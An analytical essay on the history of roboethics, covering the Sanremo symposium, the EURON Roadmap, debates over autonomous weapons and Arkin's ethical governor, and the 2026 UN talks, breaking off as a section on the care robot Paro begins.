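# Roboethics: Gianmarco Veruggio's term and the robot ethics community

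## How roboethics began: the Sanremo symposium and the EURON Roadmap

Roboethics is the ethics of the people who design, manufacture and use robots. The Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio coined the term, which entered public use in January 2004 through a symposium he chaired in Sanremo. Roboethics is a branch of applied ethics, like bioethics and computer ethics, and most of its questions are practical, such as who pays when a robot injures someone, what a household robot may record, and whether an army may let a machine decide to fire. "Robot ethics" is a broader term that also includes machine ethics, the attempt to make machines follow moral rules.

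For decades most robots were factory arms, and the people around them were technicians. By the early 2000s, robots were also entering hospitals and homes. The US Food and Drug Administration approved a robotic surgery system in July 2000, and Sony sold more than 150,000 of its Aibo robot dogs in the years after 1999. Both examples come from the 2006 Roboethics Roadmap of the EU-funded European Robotics Research Network (EURON). A robot in a hospital or a child's bedroom works among people who have no training with it and may misjudge what it is.

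### From technoethics to Sanremo

The word "roboethics" had a forerunner in "technoethics", José María Galván's name for the ethical side of technology. Galván, a theologian at the Pontifical University of the Holy Cross in Rome, spoke on the subject in 2001 at a workshop on humanoid robots at Waseda University in Tokyo. The idea came out of his collaboration with Paolo Dario, who directed a robotics laboratory at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa. In *The Birth of Roboethics*, Veruggio (2005) quotes Dario as saying that engineers now needed technoethics because they had to build robots that cooperate with human beings, whereas their predecessors had built industrial robots for specialised technical users.

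Veruggio is an electronic engineer from Sanremo who designed underwater robots for Italy's National Research Council, tested them in the Arctic and the Antarctic, and founded the Scuola di Robotica (School of Robotics) in Genoa. He dates his coinage to 2002, both in *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, a 2006 conference paper, and in *Roboetica* (Veruggio, 2015), a set of slides with "Veruggio, 2002" printed under the definition. The date rests on his own account. Independent mentions of the word come from the months after the symposium. For example, Borrello (2004), in *Maybe, the ultimate robot !*, pointed Italian readers to an interview with the writer Bruce Sterling at a January conference called "Roboethics". The two-year gap matters little, since nobody else seems to claim the word.

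The First International Symposium on Roboethics took place on 30 and 31 January 2004 at Villa Nobel, the house where Alfred Nobel spent his last years. The Scuola di Robotica organised it with Dario's laboratory and Galván's institute of theology. About a hundred experts came, according to Festival della Scienza's *Anteprima di Ciao Robot* (2007), a notice for a documentary about the event. The organisers' closing report, Scuola di Robotica's *Primo Simposio Internazionale di Roboetica* (2004), names Hirochika Inoue, one of the "fathers" of Japanese humanoid robots; Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology; and the American Sidney Perkowitz. A press conference in the Italian Senate preceded the symposium, and the President of the Republic, Carlo Azeglio Ciampi, sent a telegram praising a "new humanism".

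Two offers at the closing round table mattered more than the ceremony. Kazuo Tanie was president of the Robotics and Automation Society of the IEEE, the international engineers' association, and proposed that the society set up a committee on roboethics. Henrik Christensen, the coordinator of EURON, proposed a workshop. The IEEE society created its Technical Committee on Roboethics in 2004, with Dario, Arkin and Tanie as members, and the committee held a workshop in Barcelona in April 2005. EURON paid for the workshop Christensen had proposed, which produced the Roadmap.

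Less than four weeks after Sanremo, participants at a robot fair in Fukuoka, Japan, signed a World Robot Declaration. Its three main points are forecasts that the next generation of robots will coexist with human beings as partners, assist them "both physically and psychologically", and help bring about a safe and peaceful society. It also calls for standards and for public bodies to introduce robots, so that people will accept them more readily. Veruggio counts the declaration among the important steps towards roboethics. This is a generous assessment, because none of the main points restricts what manufacturers may build.

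### Why roboticists should do their own ethics

In 2005, Veruggio wrote that nuclear physicists and genetic engineers had faced the ethics of their work only under the pressure of "dramatic and troubling events". By the time they did, a shocked public in many countries wanted to halt the applications or put them under serious control. Robotics had not yet had such a disaster, he argued, so roboticists still had time to consider the ethics of their work before one happened.

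This argument is sensible and partly self-interested, since one of the harms at issue is that the public might stop robotics research. In *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, an interview from about five years after Sanremo, Veruggio and his colleague Fiorella Operto return to this worry, saying that fears people pick up from films could lead some cultures to obstruct advanced robotics. Veruggio's definition of roboethics has the same double purpose. The field is to develop tools that "promote and encourage the development of Robotics" for the good of society and individuals, and that help to prevent its misuse. A bioethicist who made promoting biotechnology part of the definition of bioethics would face hard questions about that choice.

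The likeness to "bioethics" was deliberate. EURON's Roadmap gives it as one reason the name caught on. The other reason it gives is that naming things makes them real, and it cites the Latin phrase *nomina sunt consequentia rerum*, which means nearly the opposite, that names follow from things. Veruggio also wanted institutions like those of bioethics, where scientists sit on committees with lawyers, philosophers and theologians.

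In the interview, however, he says that roboticists should not accept a "merely techno-scientific role" and delegate moral reflection to those other professions. He argues that economic, political and social forces set the course of robotics, rather than any law of technical progress. If roboticists abstain, they help the strongest of those forces, and he names the multinational corporations. On this view, doing roboethics is a way to influence which robots get built.

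One objection is that roboticists have a conflict of interest, because they depend on companies and ministries for money. Veruggio responds that they should collaborate with humanities scholars, who bring knowledge of ethics and law, while the engineers keep the discussion tied to what robots can do. Collaboration addresses each side's ignorance of the other's field but not the conflict of interest, and Veruggio proposes no rule for settling disagreements between the engineers and the outsiders.

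Daniela Cerqui, an anthropologist, sorted the positions she heard during the two days at Sanremo into three attitudes. Some roboticists took no interest in ethics because they regarded their work as strictly technical. Others were interested in short-term questions, such as whether using robots to help old people was good or bad by the values of their society. According to Veruggio's summary, those are the present values of industrialised countries. The third group thought about long-term questions, by which they meant the gaps between rich and poor countries or between young and old, not human extinction. They asked whether rich countries ought to develop robotics differently so that it would be more useful to poor ones.

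Worry about extinction was certainly part of the debate. Veruggio's 2005 paper opens its survey of that debate with the physicist Joseph Rotblat on self-replicating robots and the computer scientist Bill Joy on humans as an endangered species, and classes both as "apocalyptic alarm". A blog post of May 2004, *Roboethics (What, Virginia, No Singularity?)*, remarked that the word "Singularity", meaning a sudden break in history that superhuman intelligence might bring, seemed to be missing from the symposium's abstracts. Cerqui's scheme is one observer's reading of a two-day debate and includes no numbers, so it cannot show how common each attitude was.

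### Three meanings of "robot ethics", and a star

"Robot ethics" can mean at least three things, and Veruggio has tried to distinguish them, at one point with the philosopher Keith Abney. In *Roboethics*, a 2011 guest editorial for the IEEE's robotics magazine, Veruggio, Solis and Van der Loos described them as three levels. The same issue carried an article on DustCart, a project that used autonomous robots to collect rubbish bags in a small Italian town, which can serve as an example of all three.

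Roboethics proper concerns what people owe one another when they put such a machine on the street. Its questions include whether the town should allow the machine among pedestrians, what happens to the refuse collectors, and who pays if it injures someone.

Robot ethics in the narrow sense, or machine ethics, concerns the code of conduct that designers program into a robot. The robot DustCart, for example, might have a rule to stop whenever a person comes within a metre. If a bug makes it keep moving, it has broken its code, but it has no awareness of the code, and the moral responsibility stays with the people who made it. Veruggio and colleagues add that roboethics must supply the content of such rules, since somebody must first decide what behaviour is acceptable.

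"Robot's ethics", with the possessive, would be the morality of a robot with a conscience and the freedom to choose. Such a DustCart would understand why it ought to stop and could decide not to. On their account, it would make sense to blame the robot or talk about its rights only then. They call the idea speculative and do not develop it further.

The scheme is useful because it keeps arguments about programmed rules separate from arguments about whether robots can be persons. But it also takes a side on what counts as a moral agent. The philosopher Luciano Floridi holds that an artificial agent can be a moral agent, in the sense that it can do good or evil, without free will, mental states or responsibility. He calls this "mind-less morality". On his view, an ordinary DustCart might already be a moral agent, which the three levels don't allow for.

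Roboticists use words such as "intelligence", "emotion" and "autonomy" for both machines and people, and Veruggio thinks that much of the talk about robot consciousness and robot rights comes from this double use. To avoid the confusion, he also proposes in the interview to mark the machine's version with a star, so that humans have intelligence and robots have intelligence*. He compares this to mathematics, where an estimate of *x* gets a hat and a measured value gets a tilde so that nobody mistakes either for the true *x*. He wants to prevent arguments like "dogs have four legs; this thing has four legs; therefore this thing is a dog". Arguing that a robot is human because it has intelligence is invalid for the same reason, though it looks more plausible.

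The star does block that inference, but it cannot show that intelligence and intelligence* differ in kind, because anyone who writes the star has already assumed that they do. Someone who believes that a robot could one day have real intelligence will ask when the star can be dropped. Veruggio's own writing also shows how hard it is to stop using the unstarred word. In his 2005 paper, he forecasts that humanity will live with "the first alien intelligence" it has ever met, namely robots, and the Roadmap included the sentence a year later, still without a star.

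### What went into the Roadmap

Veruggio had announced the EURON workshop (the network called it an "atelier") for Rome in October 2005, but it met in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006. It was meant to survey the main ethical paradigms of different cultures, religions and faiths, and to produce a "Rosetta Stone" of guidelines adjusted to each. The organisers chose participants for their earlier work on the subject, their cross-cultural attitude and their interest in applied ethics, which excluded the uninterested roboticists Cerqui had described. More than 50 people contributed. Release 1.1 of the Roadmap, dated July 2006, runs to 42 pages.

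The Roadmap is more modest than the plan. Instead of a Rosetta Stone, it offers only a list of thirteen principles, from human dignity to responsibility towards the biosphere, with a warning that cultures will define them differently. Its contributors limited themselves to what they could foresee within ten years. For that reason they judged it premature to discuss consciousness, free will or emotions in robots, and they left out the question of whether people owe robots respect or rights. The Roadmap was to address the ethics of the humans who design, manufacture and use robots.

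Veruggio later gave a second reason for the omission, that we have to secure human rights for every human being before discussing the rights of robots. This is weaker than the argument that the discussion was premature, because the same reasoning would postpone any discussion of animal welfare, which is on the Roadmap's own list of ethical issues. But the argument from prematurity depends on a forecast that covered only a decade.

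On what a robot is, the Roadmap offers four views and does not choose between them:

- Robots are machines and nothing else, however sophisticated, and roboethics is a kind of engineering ethics.
- Robots have an ethical dimension, because technology is one of the ways in which human beings differ from animals, and a humanoid robot is a symbolic device that extends human powers (Galván).
- Robots can be moral agents without having minds (Floridi).
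- Robots will become a new species, morally as well as intellectually better than we are (J. Storrs Hall, an American writer on technology).

The Roadmap only appears even-handed. Because it covers only human duties and postpones every question about the robot's own standing, it in practice adopts the first view, perhaps with some of Galván's. That was probably the right choice for a group of engineers with a ten-year horizon, but they could have stated it openly.

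The body of the document covers eight fields of robotics, with benefits, problems and recommendations for each. The table gives one entry under every heading.

| Field | A benefit | A problem | A recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | Help with very difficult tasks | Behaviour that designers cannot predict | International technical and legal rules |
| Advanced production systems | Robots take over dangerous jobs | Loss of jobs | Education in new skills |
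| Robot servants and intelligent homes | Better quality of life | Loss of privacy | Privacy legislation |
| Network robotics | A team works on after losing most of its parts | Hackers | New fault-tolerance standards |
| Outdoor robotics | Rescue and mining where people could not survive | Conversion of civilian robots to military use | Research on the effects on nature |
| Health care and life quality | Faster recovery after surgery | Fatal breakdowns | Joint committees with bioethicists |
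| Military robotics | Fewer soldiers lost | Liability for misdeeds | Public debate |
| Edutainment (toys, teaching, art) | Lessons with real objects | Children confuse the real with the imaginary | Psychologists should monitor the effects |

The contributors took this division, with few changes, from EURON's existing research roadmap, which sorts robots by type. It made the work easy to share out among specialists, but the same problem keeps recurring without anyone examining it in depth. Liability for a robot's "misbehaviours or crimes" appears in identical words under homes, networks and the military, and the contributors don't say in any of the three places who should be liable. Veruggio had ended *La nascita della Roboetica*, the Italian version of his 2005 paper, by asking whether the designer, the user or the robot should be liable.

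The Roadmap's recommendations also often fail to match the problems it lists. For network robotics, it lists five problems, including privacy and hacking, but its only recommendation is about fault tolerance. For outdoor robotics, the contributors warn that terrorists or armies might convert civilian machines, but then recommend environmental research. The gap between rich and poor countries, which concerned Cerqui's third group and which the Roadmap mentions early on, does not appear in the recommendations for any of the eight fields.

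### The entry on humanoids

The entry on humanoids is the fullest of the eight, because a robot with a human shape, working among people, raises nearly all the problems covered in the other seven. The contributors argue that a robot in a house or a museum cannot be built with a complete description of its surroundings, so it has to learn about them, including how to tell human beings from objects. Its designers supply its first models of the world, and the robot changes them as it learns from the results of its own actions. It may eventually act in ways that its designers could not have predicted, and the contributors point out that this requires no consciousness or free will.

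From here EURON's group arrives at five demands, which it wanted working groups inside standards committees to turn into international rules for commercial robots:

- **Safety:** operators must be able to limit the robot's autonomy when nobody can guarantee its correct behaviour.
- **Security:** hardware and software keys must prevent inappropriate or illegal use.
- **Traceability:** the robot must record what it does, as an aircraft's black box does.
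- **Identifiability:** every robot must have a serial number, like a car.
- **Privacy:** encryption and passwords must protect the sensitive data that the robot needs or collects.

Suppose that a humanoid museum guide (one of the uses in the entry) knocks down a visitor. The serial number identifies the maker and the owner. The black box records what the robot did just before, which the design documents cannot show because the robot has been learning since it left the factory. The keys help to establish whether somebody tampered with it, and the limiter would have let a guard restrain it if he had seen the danger in time. These are good demands because they are specific enough for an engineer to implement and an inspector to check, and they do not depend on any view of what robots are.

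The demands for safety and traceability each raise a difficulty that the entry doesn't address. If a learning robot's behaviour is unpredictable in principle, nobody can guarantee that it will be correct, so the safety demand, read strictly, would always limit the robot's autonomy. Somebody has to decide how much assurance is enough. Traceability also conflicts with privacy. A black box that records enough to explain the accident will also hold a record of the museum's visitors, and encrypting it still leaves the question of who has the key.

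The demands also cover only the problems in the entry that engineering can address. The entry's list includes unemployment, children's attachment to machines, and the use of humanoids as "an extraordinary tool" for controlling human beings, long before any humanoid becomes conscious. The contributors respond to these problems by proposing courses to help engineers monitor long-term effects and by advising readers to promote the spirit of the Fukuoka declaration. That declaration promises that robots will assist people psychologically, while the entry lists panic, confusion and a feeling of subordination to robots among the psychological problems they may cause.

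### What a catalogue can do

The contributors stated that the Roadmap "cannot be a Declaration of Principles" because a workshop of invited experts lacked an institutional committee's authority to issue one. Veruggio and Operto (2006), in *Roboethics*, describe the approach as bottom-up, an "open work" that parliaments, laboratories, industry, schools and the media should help to write.

The catalogue suited a field that had not yet had a disaster and did not agree about its subject. Galván and Storrs Hall could never have signed the same statement about what robots are, but both could appear in the catalogue. It gave people from a dozen disciplines a common set of headings. It also recorded problems before anyone had been harmed, as Veruggio had wanted since Sanremo.

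The Roadmap says that ethical codes should include guidelines for reconciling conflicting principles, but it provides none for its own thirteen. For example, it advises professionals to follow the precautionary principle, which calls for protective measures even before science has fully established the cause of a threat. It also quotes the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini as saying that precaution should not paralyse science. Both statements are reasonable, but the Roadmap gives roboticists no test for deciding which applies to a doubtful project.

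The Roadmap is also a weak instrument by its own definitions. One chapter lists the forms that scientific ethics can take, from oaths and codes to conventions and laws, and defines a recommendation as advice that is "neither legally nor morally binding". The Roadmap ends with four recommendations: to bring roboethics before the European Group on Ethics, which advises the EU; to build a roboethics community on the model of the bioethics committees; to open a special interest group inside EURON; and to encourage public discussion. All four are meant to get more people to discuss the subject, rather than to have roboticists refuse contracts or companies withdraw products.

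Veruggio himself went beyond those limits. By the time of the interview with Operto, he was arguing for the principle that no nation or community could decide on its own to give a robot a "license to kill", a position that many of his colleagues' funders had reason to dislike.

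## The book Robot Ethics and the dispute over military robots

One such funder was the US Navy, whose Office of Naval Research paid the philosophers Patrick Lin and Keith Abney and the roboticist George Bekey, all at California Polytechnic State University, to study robots that can decide to fire without a human command. They finished in December 2008. Their group announced the result two months later in *Ethics Report on Autonomous Military Robots Released* (2009), a press release in which Lin commended the Navy office for its "foresight".

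Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, start with the advantages of military robots. A robot can clear roadside bombs or search caves without risking a soldier's life, and it doesn't tire or seek revenge for dead friends. It can also record what the soldiers around it do, which might deter crimes but may also damage trust within a squad. They then list other worries. It may be unclear who is responsible when a robot kills the wrong person, an enemy may capture or hack it, and a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may go to war more readily.

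Lin and colleagues took their standard for military robots from the roboticist Ronald Arkin. A robot should be one that "performs better than humans do on the battlefield", above all by committing fewer war crimes, but it need not be faultless. They thought this a low standard, given how often soldiers break the law. A relative standard makes sense, because a demand for perfection would rule out every human army too, but it leaves open how to measure "better". A robot that never kills out of revenge might kill more people by mistake, and a fault in its software would be in every copy.

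The early record gave some grounds for doubt. *Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2009), a shorter version of the report, describes a semi-autonomous South African cannon that malfunctioned in October 2007, killing nine soldiers and wounding fourteen. Like the Roadmap, it warns that learning robots are unpredictable, since engineers who could predict what a robot would learn would program it in. The standard is therefore hard to apply, because a robot that outperforms soldiers in a test may behave differently by the time it is used in war. Meanwhile, the US Congress wanted a third of the country's ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015.

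The three wanted to guide research on military robots, not to "encumber" it, and to prevent a public backlash. Veruggio had given much the same reason for roboethics. That aim was convenient for a Navy-funded study, but the Pentagon did need a reminder about ethics, since its own plan for unmanned systems up to 2032 did not contain the word.

### The collection of 2011

The same three researchers then edited *Robot ethics* (Lin, Abney and Bekey, 2012), which MIT Press published at the end of 2011 with a 2012 date. Its 22 chapters vary widely. James Hughes wrote on a Buddhist approach to compassionate machines, Selmer Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor on robots under divine commands, Ryan Calo on privacy, and David Levy on robot prostitutes. Three chapters concern war and two concern care. Veruggio and Abney wrote the last chapter, the only one with "roboethics" in its title.

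In *Robot Ethics*, a February 2011 blog post previewing the book, Lin sorts the issues under three headings: safety and errors, law and ethics, and social impact. This improves on the Roadmap's division by type of robot because it treats liability as a single problem of law and ethics, whether the robot is a cannon or a nurse. Armed robots fall under all three, since they can misfire, break the laws of war, and make wars easier to start.

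Arkin has no chapter in the book, although the editors had adopted his standard for the Navy. Two of his critics, Noel Sharkey and Robert Sparrow, each have at least one chapter, though Sparrow's is about whether machines can be people. The book had enough readers to warrant a successor, *Robot Ethics 2.0*, which Lin and Abney edited with Ryan Jenkins in 2017.

### Arkin's case for robot soldiers

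Arkin ran the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Georgia Tech and sat on the IEEE's roboethics committee. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he predicts that robots will eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. Those laws require an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain.

A soldier who can't tell whether the figure in a doorway is armed may shoot first to protect himself. Arkin argues that a robot can wait, because its commander can accept losing it. It can also combine information from more sensors than a person can, and it need not feel fear or anger. He adds that robots can avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. He says this probably contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian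 airliner in 1988.

Roboethicists had already raised the idea in 2006, when their Roadmap listed unemotional and potentially more ethical conduct among the benefits of military robots. The Roadmap did not argue for this claim, and the same entry listed unpredictable behaviour as a problem.

Some of the advantages Arkin claims for autonomous robots don't require autonomy. A remotely controlled robot is just as expendable, and its operator can also wait before firing. Arkin answers that distance is dangerous too, because operators in Nevada who kill people in Afghanistan may stop thinking of them as human beings. He adds that abuses occur even with a person at the controls. His case therefore depends on the claim that software would judge better than people do, not only on the robots being expendable.

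As evidence that people judge badly, he cites a 2006 survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% reported mistreating non-combatants, which meant hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging their property. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17% of the troops thought all non-combatants should count as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture, whether to save a comrade or to get important information. When the survey asked whether they would turn in a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, just 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the marines agreed.

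These figures are disturbing, and troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat people, which supports Arkin's point about emotion. But the survey covers only humans, so it can show that there is room for improvement but not that robots would do better. A targeting system also doesn't decide whether to kick people or break their property. And several causes of war crimes on Arkin's own list, such as unclear orders, an enemy who is hard to identify and pressure for a high body count, would also affect robots, because they would get their orders from the same commanders.

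Arkin's laboratory also surveyed what people would accept, with funding from the US Army Research Office. In *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, Moshkina and Arkin report on 430 usable replies to an online questionnaire that closed in October 2007. The respondents had chosen to take part, and 54% had experience in robotics research. The table gives the percentage who accepted each kind of fighter. "Remote robot" means a robot controlled by a human soldier.

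| Respondents and role | Human soldier | Remote robot | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, average of six roles | 85 | 73 | 51 |
| Policymakers, average of six roles | 92 | 82 | 62 |
| General public, average of six roles | 80 | 70 | 43 |
| Everyone, reconnaissance | 91 | 93 | 85 |
| Everyone, crowd control | 78 | 54 | 30 |

Acceptance of autonomous robots was lowest for crowd control, where the robot would mostly face civilians. The 51% figure probably overstates support, for two reasons. Respondents were told to assume that the autonomous robot would operate under the same rules of engagement as a soldier, which Arkin was still hoping to achieve. Also, more people quit the questionnaire when the questions about lethal roles began than at any other point, which Moshkina and Arkin attribute to discomfort with the subject.

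### How the ethical governor works

Arkin proposed making robots obey the laws of war with an "ethical governor", named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. He set out the design in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. The governor sits between the weapon and the software that proposes actions. It contains prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and obligations from the mission's orders. It permits lethal action only if the action breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it, so the robot may not fire even at a lawful target without an order that applies.

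Suppose an armed drone patrols a valley with orders to destroy enemy vehicles that carry heavy guns. Its cameras pick up a truck beside a farm, and the software proposes an attack.

1. **Identification:** the governor checks whether the evidence that the truck is an enemy vehicle with a heavy gun is strong enough. If it isn't, the drone does not fire.
2. **Prohibitions:** the truck is inside the permitted area, there is no hospital or mosque nearby, and nobody in it is surrendering. A single violation would stop the attack.
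3. **Obligations:** the order to destroy such vehicles applies, so an obligation requires the attack.
4. **Proportionality:** the governor compares weapons and aiming points and selects the combination that would destroy the truck with the least expected harm to the people on the farm. If even that would be excessive, the drone does not fire.

If the truck then stops outside a clinic, the order still stands, but a prohibition blocks the attack and the drone holds its fire. The drone also holds its fire if the gun turns out to be missing, because the order no longer applies, even though nothing prohibits the attack.

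Arkin's group tested the governor in simulation. One scenario was based on a 2006 case in which an American drone photographed a large gathering of Taliban at a cemetery in Afghanistan and US forces did not attack. The simulated drone did not fire either, because its rules protected cemeteries.

Suppose that the "gun" on the truck is an irrigation pipe that the software has misidentified with high confidence. No prohibition applies, but the order does, so the drone kills a farmer. The governor has real merits, since it holds fire by default and an inspector can read its rules. But it depends on other software to apply labels such as "heavy gun" and "surrendering" correctly. Arkin concedes this, and his list of "daunting problems" still to solve includes telling combatants from non-combatants and turning treaties into rules that a machine can apply.

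### Can a robot tell a civilian from a fighter?

Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, made this his main objection. He argued that a sensor might detect a human being, perhaps even a uniform, but that the law has no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code. The treaties define civilians as people who are not combatants, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A shepherd and a guerrilla who both carry rifles may look the same from the air. When soldiers can tell them apart, they do it by working out what each is trying to do.

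Arkin replies that he is predicting what future robots will do, that human soldiers also get this wrong, and that a robot can hold its fire when in doubt. The last point helps only if the robot recognises that it is in doubt, which the one with the irrigation pipe did not. Machine perception and reasoning have improved enormously since Sharkey first raised his objection, so it is a weak argument about what machines can never do, but it is still a good reason to demand evidence. Testing Arkin's prediction requires comparing robots with soldiers under the same conditions, and a simulation in which recognising the target is not the main difficulty can't provide that comparison.

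Other critics would object even to a robot that made no mistakes. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), says in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that it is wrong for an algorithm to determine who lives and dies. "That's not something that you can fix with better technology," she says. Arkin argues from outcomes that if robots kill fewer civilians, refusing to use them means more civilians die. Anyone who shares Hinds's view has to accept those extra deaths if Arkin is right about the numbers. Accepting Arkin's view means allowing robots to kill people without anyone having considered whether those particular people should die.

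### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the phrase "responsibility gap" for cases in which a learning machine does harm and no human can fairly take the blame. Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, applied the idea to weapons in his 2007 article "Killer Robots". He starts from the premise that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it. He then imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who are surrendering.

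Sparrow considers whether to blame the programmers, the commander or the machine. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and the more autonomous it is, the less they can predict what it will do. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose this target. The machine did choose it, but punishing a machine makes no sense if it cannot suffer. Since none of the three is responsible, Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong. He compares them to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control them fully but are too immature to take the blame.

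Gert-Jan Lokhorst and Jeroen van den Hoven, two Dutch philosophers, answered Sparrow in the 2011 collection. They hold that the people who design and deploy a robot remain responsible for what it does. They also think the robot's inability to suffer matters less than he supposes, because the priority after a wrong is to prevent another, and engineers can do that by repairing or reprogramming the machine.

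Lokhorst and van den Hoven seem right about most cases. An officer who sends out a weapon knowing that it is unpredictable is risking other people's lives, which is an ordinary reason to blame someone. Arkin's governor also makes it possible to find out who wrote the order that the robot was following. Blame is harder to assign when the officer was not reckless. If the aircraft had passed every test and done better than human pilots, but still bombed the surrendering column, the officer would have a good excuse. That excuse becomes stronger as weapons come closer to meeting Arkin's standard.

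So the gap is real but narrower than Sparrow claimed. Whether it is a reason to ban the weapons depends on his premise, which is open to doubt. Ordinary weapons also malfunction and kill people through no one's fault, and few philosophers conclude that every war fought with artillery is unjust.

Veruggio's objection to a robot's "license to kill" concerned who may grant it. His principle that no nation could do so alone would not forbid autonomous weapons if the nations agreed on them. It requires an international decision, which the critics soon began to seek.

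### From the conference room to the United Nations

In September 2009 Sharkey and Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with the philosopher Peter Asaro and the physicist Jürgen Altmann. Asaro had been a paid consultant on the Navy report, and Lin and colleagues had thanked two of the other founders for discussions. A coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013 and demanded a ban. Arkin preferred a moratorium until robots could meet his standard.

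Governments took up the subject in May 2014 at a meeting in Geneva of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Arkin and Sharkey both spoke there as experts. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

More than twelve years later, there are still no binding rules specifically for autonomous weapons. The convention's 128 member states met for a review conference in November 2026. Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start negotiating one. Halfway through the week, the campaign announced broad support in *98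 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but its count also included states that were only open to negotiations.

The conference ended on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), a group of government experts will "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. Russia maintained that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. The United States wanted voluntary norms. Most of the participating governments replied that the people who wrote those laws did not have automated targeting decisions in mind.

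Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text shrank during the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. At about 2 a.m., under the draft, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone.

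*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, nevertheless called the outcome a "significant achievement". The Red Cross disagreed and regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). The Red Cross has the stronger case, since the states have not even agreed that the instrument will prohibit anything. The result is also nearly the reverse of Veruggio's principle, because the consensus rule lets a single nation stop all the others from banning such weapons through the convention.

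### What is known of autonomous weapons in use

In the best-known early case, a UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that drones and other weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya the year before. The panel said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that any of them had chosen and killed a person on its own.

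Reports from late 2026 differ on how far the use of autonomous weapons has spread since. Deen writes that autonomous weapons, particularly drones, are increasingly being deployed in Ukraine, Lebanon and elsewhere. NPR describes the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, with humans still controlling them from a great distance. Activists cited by ABC News say that armed drones that can strike independently have been used in a few instances, but not widely. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, names Ukraine and Gaza as the places where campaigners say armies have tested or used such drones, and notes that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October.

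Part of the disagreement is probably about definitions. A drone that steers itself over the last few hundred metres to a target its operator picked is autonomous in one sense, but it does not select what it attacks. Outsiders also have difficulty checking whether a person or a program chose the target, because the wreck of the drone looks the same in both cases. The black box that the Roadmap's contributors wanted in every commercial humanoid could settle the question if an army installed one and let outsiders read it.

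## The dispute over care robots

A care robot can be safe and still give bad care, but EURON's *Roboethics Roadmap* barely discusses this. Its entry on health care has one line on assistive robots for patients, the elderly and the disabled, and names one benefit, a more independent life. The problems it lists there concern cost, reliability and surgery. The *Roadmap* is more enthusiastic about home robots. Robot babysitters would be "patient, talkative", and assistants to the elderly "always available". It recommends monitoring the mental health of lonely people in automated homes, but does not consider whether the automation might be making them lonely. It also counts as a benefit that a toy robot could be a "friend" or "brother" to an only child.

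Robert Sparrow and Noel Sharkey were allies in criticizing military robots, but they disagreed about care robots. Robert Sparrow wrote about care robots with Linda Sparrow, an aged-care consultant, and Noel Sharkey wrote about them with Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist.

### Paro the seal

Much of the evidence concerns Paro, a furry robot shaped like a baby harp seal. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) had been working on it since 1993, according to Times Higher Education's *My friend the robot*, and its makers called it a "mental commitment robot". *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) describes Paro as 57 cm long, 2.55 kg in weight and unable to crawl. Its light, sound, touch and posture sensors detect whether someone is holding, stroking or hitting it. It responds by moving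 its flippers and head, blinking, and crying like a seal pup. It learns the name its users give it and becomes more affectionate with use.

Paro's purpose is partly medical. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) note in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* that more than half of care-home residents with dementia have behavioural or psychological symptoms, such as agitation. Doctors commonly prescribe psychotropic drugs first, although these have side effects and may not work. Visits from animals can help, but some residents fear animals, and the animals need looking after, so Paro serves as a substitute.

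### The case against

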